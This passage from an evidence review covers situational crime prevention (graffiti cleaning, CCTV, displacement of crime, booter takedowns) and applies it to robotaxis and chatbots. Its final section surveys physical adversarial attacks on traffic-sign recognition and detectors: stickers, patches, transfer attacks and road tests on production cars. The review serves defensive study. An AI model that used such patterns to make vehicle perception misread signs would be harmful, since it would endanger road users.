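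The Clean Car Program began in May 1984 with two trains. Once a car entered the programme, staff had to remove any new graffiti within two hours or take the car out of service. At least ten times in five years, they withdrew cars during the rush hour even though the subway was already short of working trains. The programme expanded to more cars each year, and on 12 May 1989 the authority withdrew and cleaned the last car with graffiti.

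The measure worked by reducing the reward for graffiti, since graffiti writers wanted people across the city to see their names. When writers broke into yards that held cars with and without graffiti, they painted the ones that already had it. Arrests for minor graffiti and vandalism offences fell from 2,681 in 1984 to 974 in 1988.

The trains almost certainly became cleaner, but it is less clear why. There was no comparison group, and many things changed at once. The authority bought new cars, improved lighting in the yards, repaired fences within a day and had police officers work undercover as cleaners. The department responsible increased its cleaning staff from 691 to 1,622. Clean cars are also an imperfect measure of deterrence, since a car may be clean only because someone has just washed it. The fall in arrests is weak evidence too, because the police changed their methods during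 the programme.

Rapid cleaning also works only if cleaners can remove the damage. *The Evolving -- And Possibly Permanent -- Face Of Graffiti* (Gest, 2006) describes a new wave of subway vandalism that left windows beyond repair. However quickly cleaners responded, only replacing the glass would have removed the vandals' work from view.

### Where cameras work and where they do little

Cameras are supposed to deter offenders by raising their risk of being caught. *CCTV surveillance for crime prevention* (Piza, Welsh and colleagues, 2019) pooled the results of 76 studies, each with a comparison area. The Youth Endowment Fund's *CCTV Technical Report* (2023) still treated it as the most recent meta-analysis. According to the College of Policing's *Closed-circuit television (CCTV)* (2015, updated 2021), crime fell by 13% overall in places with cameras relative to places without them, but the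 effect varied widely.

| Setting | Number of studies | Result relative to comparison areas |
|---|---|---|
| Car parks | 8 | Crime 37% lower |
| Residential areas | 16 | Crime 12% lower |
| Town and city centres | 33 | No significant effect |
| Housing complexes | 10 | Significant falls in two studies |
| Public transport | 4 | No significant effect in any study |

Cameras reduced property crime by 14% but had no significant effect on disorder. Vandalism could be counted as either, so these averages do not show whether cameras prevent it. The finding for public transport is also weak evidence that cameras fail there, because four studies are too few to detect a modest effect.

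Cameras that nobody watches seem to deter few people. Piza and colleagues found that schemes in which staff watched the footage and could respond reduced crime by 15%, while unwatched cameras had no significant effect. Cameras combined with several other measures, such as lighting and fencing, reduced crime by 34%, but those installed alone or with one other measure had no significant effect. The other measures probably account for some of the 34% reduction. Piza and colleagues advise against using cameras alone.

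Assessors disagree about how far to trust the review by Piza and colleagues. The College of Policing considers it systematic enough to rule out most forms of bias. 3ie, an organisation that promotes evaluation, lists its confidence in the review as "Low" in its database.

Randomised trials are a useful check because chance decides which places get cameras. La Vigne and Lowry (2011), in *Evaluation of Camera Use to Prevent Crime in Commuter Parking Facilities*, ran one in Washington. They put cameras at the exits of half of the Metro's commuter car parks, along with warning signs, and found no effect on car crime or on crime in general. In the meta-analysis, however, cameras had performed best in car parks.

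The most likely explanation is how the cameras operated. La Vigne and Lowry report that the police did not use the pictures to investigate crimes or plan patrols, and that nobody could watch them from a central location. A camera at the exit may also miss a vandal who damages a car and leaves on foot. La Vigne and Lowry still considered a version with live surveillance worth trying, because preventing only a few crimes a month would have covered the cost.

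The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Systematic Reviews of Video Surveillance in Public Places* lists a 2017 review by Alexandrie that covered only randomised and natural experiments. Cameras reduced crime by 24% to 28% in public streets and urban subway stations but had no effect in parking facilities, which nearly reverses the pattern in the larger meta-analysis. The smaller review included only seven studies, too few to safely conclude that cameras suit streets better than car parks, and how staff use the cameras may matter more than where they are installed.

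Few studies follow a measure for long. Piza, Welsh and colleagues (2025) point out that without longer follow-ups nobody can know whether an effect lasts, fades or grows. The data on the locks in West Germany and the immobilisers in the Netherlands are unusual in covering about a decade.

### Repeat victims and repeat offenders

The risk of crime can vary widely between targets. Thieves took about one Dutch car in 200 in 1995, but van Ours and Vollaard note that most owners faced a lower risk and a small group a much higher one. Criminologists call repeated crimes against the same person or object repeat victimisation. Clarke suggests that repeat victims are prime candidates for protection, because a past attack helps to predict where the next will happen. He reports encouraging early results from an English experiment with personal alarms for repeat victims of domestic violence.

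Offending can be equally concentrated among a small number of people. New York police had detailed records on about 500 people whom they held responsible for the graffiti on trains. Before 1984, knowing who they were had achieved little, because the courts were busy with more serious young offenders and soon released the graffiti writers. Late in the programme, police identified repeat offenders by their signatures, contacted their parents and threatened to sue for the damage.

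If attacks cluster around one street or one vehicle, an operator can protect that target first. But if one person attacks whichever car passes, as Denver police believe the man who eggs Waymo's robotaxis does, extra protection for the last car he hit will do little to protect the next one.

### The objection that causes remain and the innocent pay

Clarke summarises criticisms of situational prevention from across the political spectrum. The right objects that it ignores guilt and punishment, and restricts the freedom and privacy of law-abiding people. The left considers it naive about inequality and about who has the power to define crime. Liberals say that it tinkers with symptoms and distracts governments from root causes such as unemployment, discrimination and poor schooling.

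Clarke replies that opportunity is itself one of the causes, and British suicide figures support this. *Situational measures and mechanisms* describes how total suicides fell substantially between 1958 and 1977 as non-toxic natural gas replaced poisonous coal gas in homes. Few decisions have deeper motives than suicide, yet many people did not turn to another method. Removing opportunities can presumably also prevent less deeply motivated acts, such as kicking a machine.

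*Tackling Vandalism* argues that the most important cause of an offence need not be the easiest to change. A child's upbringing may affect whether he becomes a vandal, but no government knows how to make parents love their children. It can much more easily provide stronger materials or better lighting.

Clarke answers the complaint that situational prevention restricts freedom by saying that people already lock their doors and guard their purses, and that situational prevention makes such routine precautions more efficient. He accepts that many people object to video surveillance and street closures once governments promote them. His answer is more persuasive for locks than for cameras, because a lock mainly affects its owner, while a camera in a public place records everyone who passes.

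The burden can also be financial. The Home Office researchers estimated that West German owners paid about £70 for each theft that steering locks prevented, or roughly £10 from each of seven people. This assumed that theft would otherwise have stayed at its 1960 rate, an assumption they called very optimistic. Van Ours and Vollaard put the cost of preventing a theft with immobilisers at about €1,500, a fraction of the benefit to society. Both measures look worthwhile overall on these estimates, but most of the people who paid for them would never have had a car stolen.

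A more serious problem is that partial protection can leave people without it worse off. In London and the Netherlands, the risk of theft rose for owners of older cars without anti-theft devices, though they had done nothing wrong. Neither the root-cause argument nor Clarke's reply settles whether that is fair. Protecting every target, as West Germany did, avoids the problem but costs more.

### How far the results reach a robotaxi or a chatbot

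The findings apply best to targets that stay in one place or regularly return to it, have an owner able to act, show damage visibly and attract people who act on impulse. A robotaxi has most of these features. It returns to a depot, as subway cars returned to the end of their line. One company controls the fleet and can clean or withdraw a car without having to persuade thousands of owners. Like the upper deck of a driver-only bus, the cabin has no staff to watch passengers, so damage there would not be surprising.

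The vandal's motive determines whether rapid cleaning would help. Someone who eggs a robotaxi may enjoy the throw itself or want the car off the road. Withdrawing a dirty car for cleaning deprives a graffiti writer of his audience, but it rewards a vandal who wants fewer robotaxis on the road.

Small obstacles mainly stop people who act on impulse. In 1973 the London police recovered 85% of stolen cars, which suggests that many of the thieves only wanted a ride. A passer-by who kicks a delivery robot is probably acting on a similar impulse, but a man who attacks one company's cars for months is more like the graffiti writers who cut through fences.

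A chatbot has an owner but few of the other features. It has no location to light or patrol and no surface to clean, and a user can screenshot an embarrassing answer before the company notices. Unlike the British car makers, though, the company can update every copy at once, leaving no older ones unprotected.

The studies of locks suggest that extra effort puts off many casual offenders, but car thieves lose time and risk being caught each time they fail. None of these evaluations tested a measure against people who can try again with almost no effort or risk, as a chatbot user can by typing another sentence.

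## Reviews of whether blocked crime moves elsewhere

Steering column locks and immobilisers seem to have pushed some thieves towards older cars. Criminologists have reviewed the evidence on such displacement several times since 1990, and they generally find that it occurs in a minority of cases and cancels only part of the benefit. This suggests that a company protecting its robotaxis or its chatbot would not mostly shift the crime to somebody else, though criminologists know far more about crime that moves to nearby places than about other kinds of displacement.

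### What 574 observations show

*Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) examined 102 evaluations of situational measures. Many covered more than one area, crime or form of displacement, which gave 574 observations. Displacement appeared in 26% of them and diffusion of benefits in 27%, so about half showed neither. The table gives the results by form of displacement, as reported in the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement*, where the breakdown adds up to 572 rather than 574.

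| What might change | Observations | Displacement | Diffusion of benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 62 (23%) | 100 (37%) |
| Type of offence | 140 | 36 (26%) | 22 (16%) |
| Target | 80 | 26 (33%) | 19 (24%) |
| Method | 49 | 11 (22%) | 6 (12%) |
| Time | 31 | 11 (36%) | 5 (16%) |
| All forms | 572 | 146 (26%) | 152 (27%) |

These percentages count observations rather than crimes. They do not mean that a quarter of all blocked crimes reappear somewhere else.

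Displacement and diffusion tie overall only because of the first row, place, which is the only form where diffusion was more common. Of the other 300 observations, 28% showed displacement and 17% showed diffusion. This matters for AI systems because an attacker may find it easier to switch to another machine or trick than to another district.

Some rows rest on little evidence. With 31 observations, the true rate of displacement in time could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth to a half, even if every study were sound. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* warns that many of the studies had designs too weak to give a confident answer, and that a few reported displacement or diffusion without giving data. The two people who coded each evaluation could record only whether the evidence was consistent with displacement, because a rise in crime nearby might have had some other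 cause.

Most of the studies also gave no way to compare the amount of crime displaced with the amount prevented, but thirteen did for displacement to other places. Where displacement occurred in these thirteen, it was smaller on average than the measure's benefit, and diffusion was more likely than displacement. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing reports similar findings from two older reviews. In 1993, Eck found substantial displacement in only three of 33 studies. In 1994, Hesseling found none in 40% of 55 studies, so most of those studies reported at least some.

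### The weighted displacement quotient

Guerette and Bowers compared the crime a measure displaced with the crime it prevented, using a formula from Bowers and Johnson's *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects of Crime Prevention Activity* (2003). The formula uses crime counts from three areas, before and after the measure. The target area is where the measure operates. The buffer is a nearby area where displaced crime would probably turn up. The control is a similar area that neither the measure nor the displaced crime should reach, and it shows how crime would have changed without the measure.

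The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix B* gives the weighted displacement quotient as:

WDQ = (Da/Ca − Db/Cb) / (Ra/Ca − Rb/Cb)

R is the count in the target area, D the count in the buffer and C the count in the control, and b and a mean before and after. The top of the fraction measures how the buffer changed relative to the control, and the bottom does the same for the target area.

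Suppose that a city posts attendants where robotaxis wait for passengers, and that vandalism then changes as follows. All the figures are invented.

| Area | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 200 | 120 |
| Buffer | 100 | 105 |
| Control | 400 | 360 |

Before the attendants arrived, the target area had 200/400 = 0.50 offences for each one in the control area. Afterwards it had 120/360 = 0.33, a change of −0.167. The buffer's ratio to the control area rose from 100/400 = 0.25 to 105/360 = 0.29, a change of +0.042. Dividing 0.042 by −0.167 gives a quotient of −0.25.

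The same result is easier to see in numbers of offences. Vandalism fell by 10% in the control area, so without the attendants we would expect 180 offences in the target area and 90 in the buffer. The target area had 60 fewer than expected and the buffer had 15 more. Displacement therefore offset a quarter of the reduction, leaving the city with 45 fewer offences overall than expected.

According to the same guide's *Appendix C*, a quotient above 0 indicates diffusion. Between 0 and −1, some crime moved but the measure still reduced crime overall. Below −1, the increase in the buffer was larger than the reduction in the target area. These interpretations hold only if crime in the target area fell relative to the control. If it rose, the denominator changes sign and they no longer apply.

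The arithmetic is easy to get wrong. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix D* works through a real project in a Lancashire neighbourhood. Crime fell from 207 offences to 110 in the target area and from 178 to 157 in the buffer, while it rose from 308 to 318 in the control area. The guide prints a quotient of 0.411, but its own figures give 0.26. Either number indicates diffusion, and the guide's estimate that the project prevented about 131 crimes is correct.

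A more serious weakness is that the quotient comes with no margin of error. *A simple weighted displacement difference test to evaluate place based crime interventions* (Wheeler and Ratcliffe, 2018) shows that the quotient varies widely when counts are low, because its denominator can be close to zero. In the invented example, two counts of about 100 would typically differ by 14 through chance alone, so the 15 extra offences in the buffer may be due to chance.

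Wheeler and Ratcliffe propose adding the changes in crime in the target area and the buffer, then subtracting the change in a separate control area for each. The standard error is the square root of the sum of all eight counts, one before and one after in each of the four areas. For the Lancashire project, using made-up figures for the missing second control area, they get a reduction of 118 crimes, with a 95% confidence interval from 40 to 196. If each count were only about five, the reduction would have to exceed 12 to be convincing, which is nearly impossible when the target area had only five crimes to begin with.

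### Extra policing and the streets around it

Guerette and Bowers left out targeted police tactics, which resemble posting guards where robotaxis or delivery robots gather. *Spatial displacement and diffusion of benefits among geographically focused policing initiatives* (Bowers, Johnson and colleagues, 2011) reviews 44 studies of patrols, crackdowns and similar efforts in small areas. The original researchers reported displacement to nearby places in 39% of the studies and diffusion in 43%. The diffusion figure may be too low, since researchers never looked for it in about half of the studies. More than half of the studies also had no control area.

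Sixteen studies had enough data to pool. Some allowed several estimates, so Bowers and colleagues pooled the results twice, first with the most favourable estimate from each study and then with the least favourable. Relative to control areas, crime in the policed areas fell by 28% using the most favourable estimates and 13% using the least favourable. In the surrounding areas it fell by 12% and 4% (odds ratios of 1.14 and 1.04), though the 4% fall could easily be due to chance. Even the least favourable estimates gave no sign that crime had generally moved into the surrounding areas. CrimeSolutions cites only the 1.14 in its summary, which makes diffusion look more certain than it is.

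The kind of policing may matter too. Schemes that simply put more officers on the street left nearby crime unchanged. Schemes in which police studied a problem and tried to change its causes, or worked closely with residents, were associated with slightly less crime nearby, but that difference was not statistically significant.

A comparison with neighbouring streets would miss offenders who cross the city. Telep, Weisburd and colleagues (2014), in *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits in large-scale geographic areas*, therefore looked at measures that covered medium-sized or large areas. They found 43 studies and pooled 20. Crime fell significantly where the measures operated, with no significant displacement or diffusion of benefits overall. The evaluation body 3ie has low confidence in this review and in the one by Bowers and colleagues, as it does in the camera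 review by Piza and colleagues.

The largest body of evidence concerns hot spots, small places such as street corners or single addresses where crime is concentrated. Braga, Turchan and colleagues (2019), in *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime*, found 65 studies with 78 tests of extra policing at such places. Crime fell noticeably in 62 of the tests. Displacement or diffusion was also checked in 46 tests, and their pooled result was a small diffusion of benefits. Braga and Weisburd (2020) draw the same conclusion from this review and its earlier editions, which Braga led.

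The College of Policing adds that only one study reported a statistically significant displacement effect, but several others found signs of it. In Philadelphia, officers patrolled 60 violent places on foot for 12 weeks, while 60 similar places had no foot patrols. According to Temple University's *PFPE research summary*, the patrols prevented 90 violent offences, or 53 after accounting for displacement. Displacement to nearby streets therefore offset about 40% of the benefit, but the patrols were still worthwhile.

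Displacement and diffusion can also happen together. When police in Newark saturated one area with patrols, overall violence fell there, in the surrounding blocks and during the hours when the patrols were off duty. But Braga and colleagues report signs that robbery shifted to those blocks and hours. An operator that counted all incidents together could miss such a shift.

### Why displacement is usually partial

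Moving to another place or type of crime takes effort, and many offenders don't think it is worth it. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing reports that after police and planners disrupted a street prostitution market in London, many of the women gave up prostitution. Researchers learned that many had worked there only because it was an easy way to earn money. In Sweden, new identity checks greatly reduced cheque fraud, and researchers found no increase in a range of other crimes the fraudsters might have taken up.

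Offenders also know the streets around their homes, workplaces and friends, and committing crimes in an unfamiliar district takes more preparation and carries more risk. Crime is therefore less likely to move to places farther from the original spot. Offenders are also limited to the methods they know, because a new one takes time to learn. Even a determined offender may commit fewer crimes for a while.

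Finally, some offences depend on the mood or temptation of the moment. People who offend out of emotion are less likely than people who offend for money to look for a substitute once the situation has changed. Even some burglars, who have a clear financial motive, give up easily. In Bennett and Wright's 1984 study, only 43% of the burglars interviewed said they would look for another opportunity after being thwarted. Some took the failure as a sign of bad luck and did nothing more that day.

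The same three reasons help explain the exceptions. A London car thief who met a steering lock could find an older car without one on the same street and steal it by the method he already knew, so neither effort nor unfamiliarity held him back. Changing method can be just as convenient. After gates closed off the alleys behind a group of English houses, burglars entered more often from the front, though burglary in the area still fell substantially.

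Police operations may also keep crime from moving to neighbouring streets by putting offenders in custody. Bowers and colleagues could not rule out this explanation, but they consider it unlikely to be the main one, because situational measures produce similar results and mostly do not rely on arrests.

### Attack-for-hire services after police action

These reasons might matter little online, where nobody has to travel. The best test so far comes from booters, websites that sell denial-of-service attacks. These attacks send a website or home connection so much traffic that it stops working. A month's subscription typically costs $10 to $20 and requires no technical skill, so most customers are casual attackers renting a skilled attacker's work.

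Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Booting the Booters*, measured how the number of attacks changed after police intervened. They used five years of records from decoy machines that detect one common kind of attack, and compared the weeks after each intervention with the usual seasonal pattern. Well-publicised court cases, a distant threat to most customers, had no consistent effect.

Closing a single booter reduced attacks significantly but briefly, while wider disruption had a longer effect. In October 2016 HackForums, a large forum, removed the section where booters advertised, after its owner spoke by phone with an FBI agent. Attacks worldwide fell for 13 weeks. In December 2018 the FBI announced three arrests and seized 15 web addresses, which took seven booters offline at once. Attacks fell by a third for at least ten weeks, over a holiday period when they normally increase.

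If customers had simply moved to other booters, the total would have stayed the same, so the fall is good evidence that displacement was incomplete for a time. The decoy machines could miss a switch to another kind of attack, but Collier and colleagues also collected the running totals that booters display on their own sites. These covered at least three-quarters of active booters from late 2017 and showed large drops at the same times. Neither source could detect customers who gave up booters and began harassing people in some other way. The study also had no control group, so it used the seasonal pattern for comparison.

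Effort and familiarity seem to have mattered even here. A replacement for the HackForums section appeared a few months later and attracted almost 800 members, but it closed in April 2018 and its successors never became popular. Customers could switch websites in seconds, but somebody had to keep the new website's servers running. In their conference slides, Collier and colleagues describe this work as tedious and low-status, and see it as the market's weak point.

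Impulse may also have played a part. For about six months from December 2017, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts warning people who searched for booters that denial-of-service attacks are illegal. Collier and colleagues count this campaign among the interventions that worked.

Police have since acted on a larger scale, seizing about 60 web addresses in two waves, in December 2022 and May 2023. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) studied the results using web traffic, millions of attack records and chats among users. FastNetMon, a security vendor, reports the study's main finding as fast recovery but lasting disruption in its summary, *Cambridge study examines global law enforcement efforts against DDoS-for-hire services* (2025).

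The reasons displacement is only partial therefore hold online too, but apparently only for weeks or months, and the evidence comes from a market where casual attackers depended on a few suppliers. Ife and colleagues call relocation effectively free for cybercriminals. That is probably true for attackers who can work unaided, but less so for those who must first find a new seller.

### Where attacks on AI systems might go

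None of these reviews covers attacks on AI systems, so any forecast for robotaxis, delivery robots or chatbots is an inference from other crimes. On the street, the most common form of displacement will probably be a change of target. Where several companies run robotaxis in one district, a vandal who avoids one company's cars can attack another's in the same place and in the same way. If one company withdraws its cars from the district, a committed vandal may turn to a rival's cars or to delivery robots.

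Whether blocking an attack displaces it should depend on the attacker's motive. A passer-by who kicks a robot because it is in his way is unlikely to go looking for another. The persistent egg-thrower in Denver is more likely to try again. If he dislikes robotaxis in general, he could switch to another company's cars, but if he has a grudge against Waymo, he is more likely to keep targeting its cars on a different street, at a different hour or by a different method.

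The effort of learning an unfamiliar system protects chatbots less, because most work in much the same way and a prankster who has learned to use one can quickly switch to another. There is usually no supplier for the police to close. The nearest equivalent may be the forums and video channels where people share tricks. Platforms that removed such posts might slow down people who only copy others, but the booter evidence suggests that the effect would be temporary.

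Some online attackers, however, have no good alternative target. A customer who wants a refund from one airline gains nothing by fooling another airline's chatbot, and someone who wants to embarrass a particular brand has to make that brand's chatbot blunder. Such people would be more likely to change their method than their target. A teenager blocked by an age check may look for another way past it or for a site without one.

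Displacement can also be beneficial. Bowers and colleagues note that, according to Barr and Pease's 1990 review, even total displacement sometimes left society better off because the crime was distributed less harmfully. If a measure led people to throw eggs at parked robotaxis instead of stepping in front of moving ones, the number of incidents would stay the same but the danger would fall.

An operator could measure much of this with the quotient or with Wheeler and Ratcliffe's version of it. The buffer could be something other than a place, such as another company's cars in the same district, the same cars at other hours or a different kind of attack on them, provided that a comparable control exists. Using another company's cars would require that company to share its incident records. The operator would also need enough incidents to detect an effect. Wheeler and Ratcliffe calculate that,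 with 100 incidents in each of the four groups, a measure must prevent about 40, counting both the protected group and the buffer, before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

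## Laboratory and road tests of physical adversarial examples

Researchers who study physical adversarial examples play the attacker themselves, whereas studies of locks, cameras and patrols record what real offenders did. They put a printed pattern in front of a camera and count how often the software misreads the object. They imitate a skilled attacker, but the results are also relevant to casual attackers, who could copy a finished pattern without understanding it.

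Results depend heavily on whether researchers test a classifier or a detector, which has to find the objects in a wider scene before it labels them, as the software in a car does. Results also depend on what the attacker knows. Researchers who compute a pattern on the model they test are assuming that the attacker has a copy of the target's software. A transfer attack, in which the pattern is computed on a different model, is more realistic for commercial cars because manufacturers keep their software secret.

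Many of the experiments use traffic signs. Pavlitska, Lambing and Zöllner (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition*, explain that altered signs are easy to print and that a car reads signs with its camera alone, so lidar cannot correct a mistake.

### Early tests on signs and clothing

Kevin Eykholt and colleagues presented the best-known early test at a conference in 2018. According to Pavlitska and colleagues, Eykholt's team put printed stickers on traffic signs and tested them first in a laboratory and then from a moving car. The stickers could make a classifier mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. But the researchers had set up the classifiers themselves, and one was a network with only four layers. They also did not test whether a system could find the sign in the street.

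Researchers then disputed whether detectors were as easy to fool. Lu and colleagues reported that the altered stop signs did not fool two common detectors. They later managed to fool a detector, but doing so in the real world took large, obvious changes. Eykholt's group also extended its method to a detector but tested this version only in a stationary laboratory setting.

Other researchers have tried patterned clothing against software that detects people. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reused two such patterns as digital images and left tests on printed clothes for future work.

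In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) tested altered speed-limit signs on a production car instead of research models. They drove the car, an unnamed model, around a closed track in the Negev desert at 30 to 70 km/h, past a mixture of ordinary and altered signs. About 40% of the altered signs fooled the car's sign recognition, and those signs worked on almost every lap. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the system showed the wrong limit they intended or froze for about a minute, and as a failure if it showed nothing.

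That 40% is not the chance that a first attempt would work, because Morgulis and colleagues started with about 1,500 candidate signs and printed only a small set of the most promising. They tested one car and recorded only its sign-recognition output, not whether the car or its driver would have acted on the mistake.

### Four production cars

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reports the broadest road test so far. Wang and colleagues found six earlier works that had used printed patterns to hide or fake signs in the physical world. Only two of these had tested a commercial vehicle, and each tested a single model. Wang and colleagues borrowed or rented four cars, all 2023 or 2024 models from the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. They informed the manufacturers of the results but have not published which model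 each result belongs to.

Two of the cars recognise stop signs and three recognise speed limits, which gave the researchers five functions to attack. They reproduced three published attacks meant to stop a car from recognising a sign, and computed each attack on two research models. They tested all 30 combinations of attack, model and function, driving past the sign three times for each. The cars recognised the unaltered signs on every run.

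The attack failed every time in 28 of the 30 combinations and succeeded every time in the other two, an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for transfer between research models.

| Attack, by year of publication | Transfer success in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the four cars |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| 2019 | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
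| 2022 | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% | 2 of 30 |

The published success rates did not even predict which attack would do best. The 2022 paper reported success against an unnamed commercial vehicle, but its attack had no effect on any of these four cars. The 2018 attack had the lowest published rate, but one version defeated a car's stop-sign function on all three runs.

Both successful attacks were on the stop-sign function of the same car. No attack worked on that car's speed-limit function or on the other three cars. Wang and colleagues do not know why this one function is so weak. They suggest that the manufacturer may have adjusted it to avoid false alarms, or may have been slow to adopt newer models.

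The risk to a particular fleet depends on which software its cars use, so the average of 6.67% does not describe it. Either of the two successful attacks may work on every car in a fleet that uses the vulnerable software, but perhaps none of the tested attacks would work on a fleet that uses the software from one of the other cars. The average is more relevant to an attacker who does not know what software a car uses. A casual attacker who copied a published pattern would most likely achieve nothing and would have no easy way of knowing which cars it affected.

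Three runs are also very few. An attack that fails all three times could still have a true success rate of up to 63%, at 95% confidence. Wang and colleagues argue that more runs would probably have changed little, because the software has many chances to recognise the sign during each approach. They also stopped at three because testing every sign three times took more than two hours per car, and 30 runs would have taken so long that the daylight changed.

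Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. This is too high, because they count the sales of five brands to keep the manufacturers anonymous but tested cars from only four. Leaving out the fifth brand would reduce the share to between 19% and 30%, depending on which brand it is. Even this range holds only if one model represents everything a brand sells.

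The researchers ran the test on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons, with the cars moving at 5 mph. They had only just put up the signs, so no map could have included them and the cars had to rely on their cameras. A robotaxi that also consults a map of known signs might do better. The researchers judged success by whether the car displayed the sign to the driver at the right moment, and did not test whether any car would have braked.

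### How remembering a sign protects a car

Wang and colleagues think the cars' memory of signs may be a major reason the attacks failed. To test this, they parked each car facing a sign, showed the sign for one or three seconds, and hid it for up to a minute. They then drove past where it had been. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. Ordinary tracking software, which follows an object from one image to the next, typically discards an object within three seconds of it disappearing. These cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed its position.

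An attack has to work every time the software checks for signs to keep a sign hidden from such a car, because the car needs to recognise the sign only once. Suppose the software checks ten times during an approach, and the attack makes it miss the sign each time with probability 0.9. If the checks are independent, the probability that it misses the sign all ten times is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If the probability of a miss at each check were 0.5, the sign would stay hidden on about one approach in 1,000.

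The 35% figure treats the ten looks as independent, which is a simplification, because successive looks come from nearly the same position in nearly the same light. Software that has just missed a sign will probably miss it again. If all ten looks gave the same result, the attack would hide the sign on 90% of approaches and memory would not help. The true figure should lie between 35% and 90%.

Wang and colleagues use a more detailed version of the same calculation. They divide the approach into stretches, each just long enough for the car to memorise a sign, and multiply the attack's success rates on all of them. The number of stretches is d / (v·t), where d is the distance at which the car can first recognise the sign, v is its speed and t is the time it needs to memorise the sign. If d is 30 metres and t is half a second, there are four or five stretches at 30 mph and about 27 at the 5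 mph of the road test. The slow speed therefore gave the cars many more chances to memorise the sign than they would have on an ordinary street, so the test may underestimate how often the attacks would work there.

The multiplication also shows why an average over all distances can mislead. If an attack always works in one half of the approach and never in the other, its average success rate is 50%, but a car with memory will recognise the sign every time. Wang and colleagues measured the three attacks outdoors at several distances, against research models that the attacker knew fully. They then estimated the effect of memory over a range of speeds and memorising times.

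| Attack, by year of publication | Average success over all distances | Estimated success against a car with memory |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| 2019 | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| 2022 | 47.5% | 5.2% |

When the researchers repeated the exercise with six research models that the attacker did not know, the average fell from 39.1% to 12.6%, much closer to the 6.67% they measured on real cars.

But memory cannot be the whole explanation, because two attacks fooled a car that has it, and the one car without it resisted all six attacks the researchers tried. Four cars are too few to show how much memory contributes, and Wang and colleagues call it only "one potential major factor". The attacks may also fail because commercial software differs too much from the research models on which attackers compute their patterns.

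A car's memory does not protect it against false signs. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) report that two production cars accepted their false signs in 97% of runs.

### How viewpoint changes the result

Some "physical" tests use conditions very different from those on the road. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) tested altered signs printed on A4 paper, much smaller than real signs, and its example photographs were taken from half a metre away. A car that first recognised a stop sign at that distance could not stop in time.

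In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) measured how much the camera's position matters. They attached printed patches to seven objects, including three traffic signs, a laptop and a book, and took about 305 pictures of each scene from different positions. The patches caused the intended mistake in 45% of the matched photographs. The test favored the attacker, because Yuan and Zhang computed the patches on the same classifier they tested.

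The success rate varied widely with the camera's position. From less than a metre away and at a steep angle, the patches worked in only 0.19% of photographs. Researchers often simulate a change of view by pasting a patch into a digital picture and tilting or shrinking it. For the same close, steep views, this method predicted a success rate of 59.85%. A pasted patch can stay clear in a picture where a real one, seen from the side, would be almost unreadable. Over all views together, the method predicted 52%, not far from the actual 45%, so a simulation can be roughly right on average and still be very wrong for particular views.

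Yuan and Zhang propose a different method. They reconstruct a real scene in three dimensions from ordinary photographs, add the patch to the reconstruction, and view it from any position. This method predicted a success rate of 46% overall and 0% for the close, steep views. It was less accurate beyond three metres, where it predicted 42% and 35% for two ranges of angle, while the photographs gave 25% and 20%. Cars have to read signs from much farther away, so the method still needs checking at those distances.

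Yuan and Zhang also applied it to 28 driving scenes from a dataset published by Waymo. The patches in these scenes existed only in the reconstructions. Their effect faded faster as the view changed than it had in scenes centred on a single object, and it differed between the two detectors tested. Neither detector was a complete driving system with lidar and radar, so the experiment does not measure how a robotaxi would behave.

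Zheng and colleagues found a similar effect of distance when they used a phone to take 540 pictures of 30 printed patches meant to stop software from detecting people. They measured average precision, a score that falls when a detector misses people or reports some who are not there. The patches became less effective as the distance increased to nine metres, with the score rising from 60% to 85%.

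### A claim of stronger transfer

The low success rate on production cars might not last if attacks transferred better between models. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, claim that their method, AdvAD, improves transfer. They tested its patches on three detectors but had used two of them to compute the patches, so only the results on the third show whether the patches transfer to an unknown model.

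On that detector, with a standard collection of photographs, AdvAD's patch reduced the detection score to 32%, compared with 37% for the best earlier patch and 52% for a plain white square. AdvAD therefore transfers slightly better than its predecessors. An older patch did slightly better in one of Zhu and colleagues' six comparisons, although they write that AdvAD consistently outperforms earlier attacks.

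There is less evidence from physical tests. Zhu and colleagues describe high success rates with printed patches, but they give example pictures instead of numbers and did not test a commercial car. Their results give little reason to expect production cars to miss signs more often now than in the test by Wang and colleagues.

### Defences against patches

Zheng and colleagues tested 11 defences against 13 attacks, using 11 detectors and 94,000 digital images. Most of the defences try to find a patch in the image and remove it before the detector runs. Without a defence, the average detection score under attack was 31%. The best defence raised it to 77% and was also among the fastest.

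Another defence did almost as well on the digital images, with 76%, but many others did better when Zheng and colleagues tested printed patches. The defence tended to mistake people for patches and remove them from the picture. In a car, erasing a pedestrian would be worse than most of the attacks the defence is meant to stop. It also took about 30 seconds to process each image, which is too slow for driving.

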